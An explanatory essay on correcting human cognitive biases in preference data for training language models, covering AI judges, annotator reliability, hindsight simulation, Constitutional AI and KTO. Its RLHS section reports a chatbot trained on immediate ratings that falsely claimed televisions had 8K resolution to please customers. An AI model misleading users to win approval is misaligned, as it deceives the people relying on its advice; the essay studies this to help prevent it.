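| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β and three biased labels for every correct one, the model was right far less than a quarter of the time, because optimisation had made it almost certain to repeat the majority's error. With the judge's help, the model trained on the same labels did better than it had before training. A second model improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

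These effects are large, but the design favoured the method. Every pair contained one answer known to be right, and the researchers used this knowledge to choose k and θ and to correct the judge, a small language model. For each bias, they checked the judge's verdicts on 20 cases with known answers and reversed its verdicts if they were consistently wrong.

After this correction, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, compared with the 67.6% that the policy achieved with the judge's help. Training directly on the judge's choices might therefore have worked at least as well. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so they did not test this alternative.

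The gain depended on whether the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers note that a poor judge did no harm, but with a fixed β the model was already wrong almost every time, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

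A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased answer in 98.0% of pairs on the smaller set, so recognising textbook biases is probably no longer the main difficulty. Real annotators seldom choose between a correct answer and one containing a single well-known fallacy. They may pick a long, confident and mostly accurate answer for several reasons, some better than others.

### Measuring how reliable people are

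Developers can also estimate β by testing people. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied three ways of teaching a robot: showing it what to do, comparing two of its routes, and stopping it partway. They first gave a person a goal and found the β that best explained each type of feedback from that person. They then used these values to infer goals they didn't know.

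In their simulations, setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose someone chooses an option whose true reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. With β = 1, the choice formula gives this a probability of 12%, so the true reward remains plausible. With β = 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, and a learner will conclude that the person wanted something else.

A fitted β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were too optimistic, and knowing the exact bias often worked much better than any β. In a study with seven real people, fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by using slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people made few mistakes in them. Ghosal and colleagues themselves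 warn against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational.

When all the feedback consists of comparisons, β can change which answer scores higher only if it varies between labels or annotators. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate how reliable annotators are relative to one another, without test questions, by assuming that they all value the same things. If one annotator prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first annotator's β is about twice the second's. In a task where people advised an agent on which actions to take, estimating reliability this way worked better than treating everyone as equally reliable.

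The assumption that annotators share the same values is a weakness when they also share a bias. If most annotators like confident answers, the method will treat confidence as something they value. It will then give the highest β to those who prefer confident answers most consistently, and an annotator who checks the facts will look unreliable. Although the method can reduce the influence of careless annotators, it may give more weight to those who are consistently wrong.

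A more ambitious approach replaces the choice formula with a model built to choose as people do. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues use such a model to infer what people value. If the model includes the effect of a decoy, a developer can attribute that effect to how people choose rather than to what they want. Someone still has to decide which patterns to attribute to how people choose.

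### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach keeps the choice formula and gives evaluators more information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence this prediction. In their main example, a chatbot advises a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications of the three televisions. After training on immediate ratings, one model claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

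In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing that outcome. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. An inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice, but the chatbot has no incentive to create the inaccuracy.

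To test the method on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants, told each what to look for and assigned them to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

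| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the chatbots barely showed in participants' ratings until they knew the outcome. But a shop is an easy case, because a product either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. Simulating the results of advice about a quarrel is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences may need more adaptive simulation.

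### AI judges with written principles

A language model simulated the evaluators who produced the training data for both chatbots, so the first chatbot learned from an AI's immediate ratings to mislead people. This is a warning for developers who hope to avoid human error by replacing annotators with AI. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known method of this kind. A model criticises and compares answers according to written principles, and its comparisons train the reward model.

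An AI judge doesn't get tired, and anyone can read and dispute the written principles it applies, which isn't true of a contractor's intuition. But a judge applying a principle that favours honest answers still needs to know which televisions have 8K resolution. If it knows only what the customer knows, the same false claim can mislead them both. Liang and colleagues cite research in which AI feedback produced results similar to those of human feedback. Similar results are a good reason to use AI feedback where it is cheaper, but they aren't evidence that it corrects human mistakes.

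The wording of a principle can matter a great deal. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, wrote the set of 205 questions that Horter and colleagues used. They tested older models with no warning, with a request to look for cognitive biases in general, and with a request to look for the particular bias in the question:

| Model | No warning | General warning | Particular bias named |
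|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.2% correct | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 44.4% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.4% | 43.9% | 50.2% |

The models evidently had relevant knowledge that they didn't use until prompted. But naming the bias reveals part of the answer, and a developer usually won't know which bias to name. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the bias, it named the exact one for 65% of the questions.

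### A method that borrows from human bias

Some researchers have built a description of human bias into the training objective instead of trying to remove it. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. With the typical values from their experiments, a gain of $100 has a subjective value of 100^0.88, or about 58, and a loss of $100 has −2.25 times that value, or about −129.

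Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this theory to language models. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need comparisons. It learns from single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training tries to maximise the value of each answer, which for a desirable one is

w₁ / (1 + exp(−a(s − z)))

Here s is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability. The reference point z is the average of s over the model's own answers, and a sets how quickly the value levels off. For undesirable answers, the formula reverses the sign of s − z and uses the weight w₂ instead of w₁.

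Loss aversion would mean making w₂, the weight on undesirable answers, larger than w₁, the weight on desirable ones. KTO's theory allows this, but both weights default to 1. In the experiments, KTO generally worked best when desirable answers had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on undesirable answers could help when the aim is to prevent harm, such as toxic language.

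On a test of school mathematics, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for the same model trained with DPO on the same data. It still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line reduced the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. Later projects have built on the method, including *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factually accurate.

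One proposed explanation is that KTO ignores labels that conflict strongly with what the model has learned. A label's weight in training depends on the slope of the curve, which falls from 0.25 in the middle to less than 0.01 when a(s − z) is −5. In DPO, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99 over the same range, so the labels that conflict most with what the model has learned have the most influence. Ignoring these labels helps if they are mistakes, but does harm if they come from the few annotators who knew something the model hadn't learned.

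KTO therefore deals better with random errors than with shared ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when labels contradict each other, the default version favours the majority, and in the Linda problem the majority is wrong. They also say that a curve based on gambles for money almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. The method's success is evidence that its training objective is useful, but not that people want a model to respect loss aversion.

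### When a bias is a useful shortcut

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that many of these biases are errors. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error or no verifiable error. In the Linda problem, for example, a reader may reasonably take "Linda is a bank teller", printed next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, judging the second description more likely breaks no law of probability.

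Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, which means judging a way of deciding by how well it works in a particular environment rather than by whether it is logically consistent. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) points out that Savage thought expected utility theory applied only to "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible outcome. Outside small worlds, a simple rule may do better than an attempt at exact calculation.

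Biases may also harm people less than is often assumed. Gigerenzer cites a review that looked for evidence of such harm and found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited in more than 100 studies of circular preferences. In over 1,000 studies of preference reversals, the reversals and the harm from them largely disappeared when people got financial feedback or others could profit from their inconsistency. The review also found little evidence that framing effects harm people. Gigerenzer accepts that a lack of evidence for harm doesn't prove there is none.

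Dentella and colleagues apply a similar argument to language models. A doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be responding to useful information. They also argue that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. If a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and can swerve to hit one, both staying on course and swerving are moral choices. Anyone who corrects a bias towards inaction has to decide what the car should do instead.

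This is a good argument against removing every bias on a list, but it doesn't justify leaving them all in. Advice that changes when a user swaps "yes" and "no" in a question is hard to defend as an adaptation to anything. A shortcut that works when people judge each other may also fail when they judge a model. Among colleagues, confidence is some guide to knowledge, partly because people who are often confidently wrong lose their reputation. But a model trained to win approval can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Trusting confidence then fails Gigerenzer's own standard, which is whether a rule suits its environment.

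### When a correction overrides a value

Suppose a user asks whether to move their savings into shares, and an annotator prefers the answer that recommends caution. An AI judge may attribute this preference to loss aversion and lower the label's β. But the annotator may know what it is like to be unable to pay the rent after a bad month, and think that a loss matters more than an equal gain. The judge would then be giving the label less weight because it treated the annotator's values as an error.

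Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies behind the biased one. Infante and colleagues criticise this picture of an inner rational agent. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model which inherits a bias can pass it on to users who trust its answers. Their defence is convincing for the Linda problem on its usual reading, but much weaker for loss aversion, which the larger dataset they used also tests.

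Gigerenzer objects to governments "nudging" citizens towards better choices on the assumption that people can't learn to overcome their biases. People can ignore a nudge, but annotators don't know when their labels have lost most of their influence, so they can't object. If the judge often classes one group of annotators' choices as biased, that group will also have less say in how the model behaves. This matters most when annotators are supposed to exercise authority on the public's behalf.

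### A judge that learned from people

An AI judge of human error has learned from human writing and, in most cases, human judgements. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models on eight kinds of bias and found that they gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. A judge that shares the annotators' bias may approve the mistaken labels it is supposed to catch.

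The circularity is only partial, because noticing an error in someone else's answer can be easier than avoiding it oneself. Models also learn logic from textbooks, and some of their training uses answers that a program has checked. But in their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues needed known answers to find where the judge was consistently wrong. Without those answers, the method would have given less weight to correct labels where the judge was biased, which would have strengthened the error.

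A judge can also inherit mistakes from the experts who defined the biases. Basketball fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Psychologists called this a fallacy after a study found that players did about as well after hits as after misses. Decades later, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the study had used the wrong standard of comparison.

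Three flips of a fair coin are enough to reproduce the error. Two of the eight possible sequences have no flip after a head. In the other six (HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH and THT), the shares of flips after a head that are also heads are 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average about 42%, not 50%. A player with no hot hand should therefore appear to do worse after hits in short sequences, and one who does equally well shows some sign of a hot hand.

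*Key Insight* (2015), a commentary on the discovery, asks how the original researchers, their reviewers and thousands of other scholars could have missed it for so long. It adds that nobody disputes that people are biased toward seeing patterns in random events. But before the discovery, an AI judge trained on the psychological literature would probably have lowered the β of any annotator who believed in the hot hand.

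### Ways to limit the corrections

Developers could answer many of these objections by correcting only clear errors of logic or fact. They would discount the label favoring Mercury as the hottest planet but leave the annotator's caution about savings alone. This protects people's values fairly well but leaves out most of what makes human feedback difficult. Developers can often check clearly right or wrong answers without preference labels. Most comparisons between two competent answers involve tone, emphasis or how much risk to accept, which the rule doesn't cover. Someone must also decide which errors are clear, and experts once considered both the Linda problem and the hot hand clear cases.

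A developer could instead show annotators the suspected error and ask whether they want to change their choice. Gigerenzer's evidence suggests that people can learn to avoid many errors when they get the information in a suitable form. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Most people can't work out from these percentages how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill, but it is easier with whole numbers. Of 100 people, 10 are ill and nine of them test positive. Nine of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of the people with positive results are ill.

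Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists answered a question of this kind about breast cancer correctly. After training in converting the percentages into whole numbers, 87% did. In another study, a two-hour course raised students' success rate from 10% to 90%, where it remained three months later. People who correct their own answers after an explanation like this still choose the label themselves, and the developer gets a better one.

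Confirmation works less well when no calculation can show which choice is right. Asking "Did you choose this because you are afraid of losses?" itself frames the choice, and people may agree because they trust the machine. Wu's participants often defended choices they hadn't made. A developer could test for this by sometimes suggesting a correction known to be wrong. If annotators accepted wrong corrections about as often as right ones, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that a correction was right. The test can't be used for questions of taste or value, where no correction is known to be wrong.

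Showing people the consequences of advice avoids telling them they are irrational, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that it can change their judgement considerably. But people may then judge the advice by how it happened to turn out. Recommending a treatment that works for 95% of patients is good advice even for the other 5%, who may rate it badly. Showing evaluators many simulated outcomes, in proportion to how likely they are, would reduce this problem if the simulation were accurate. For most advice, an AI model would have to simulate the outcomes, and its errors could be as hard to detect as those of an AI judge. If the advice changes what a person cares about, seeing its consequences also can't determine whether the rating should reflect their values before or after the change.
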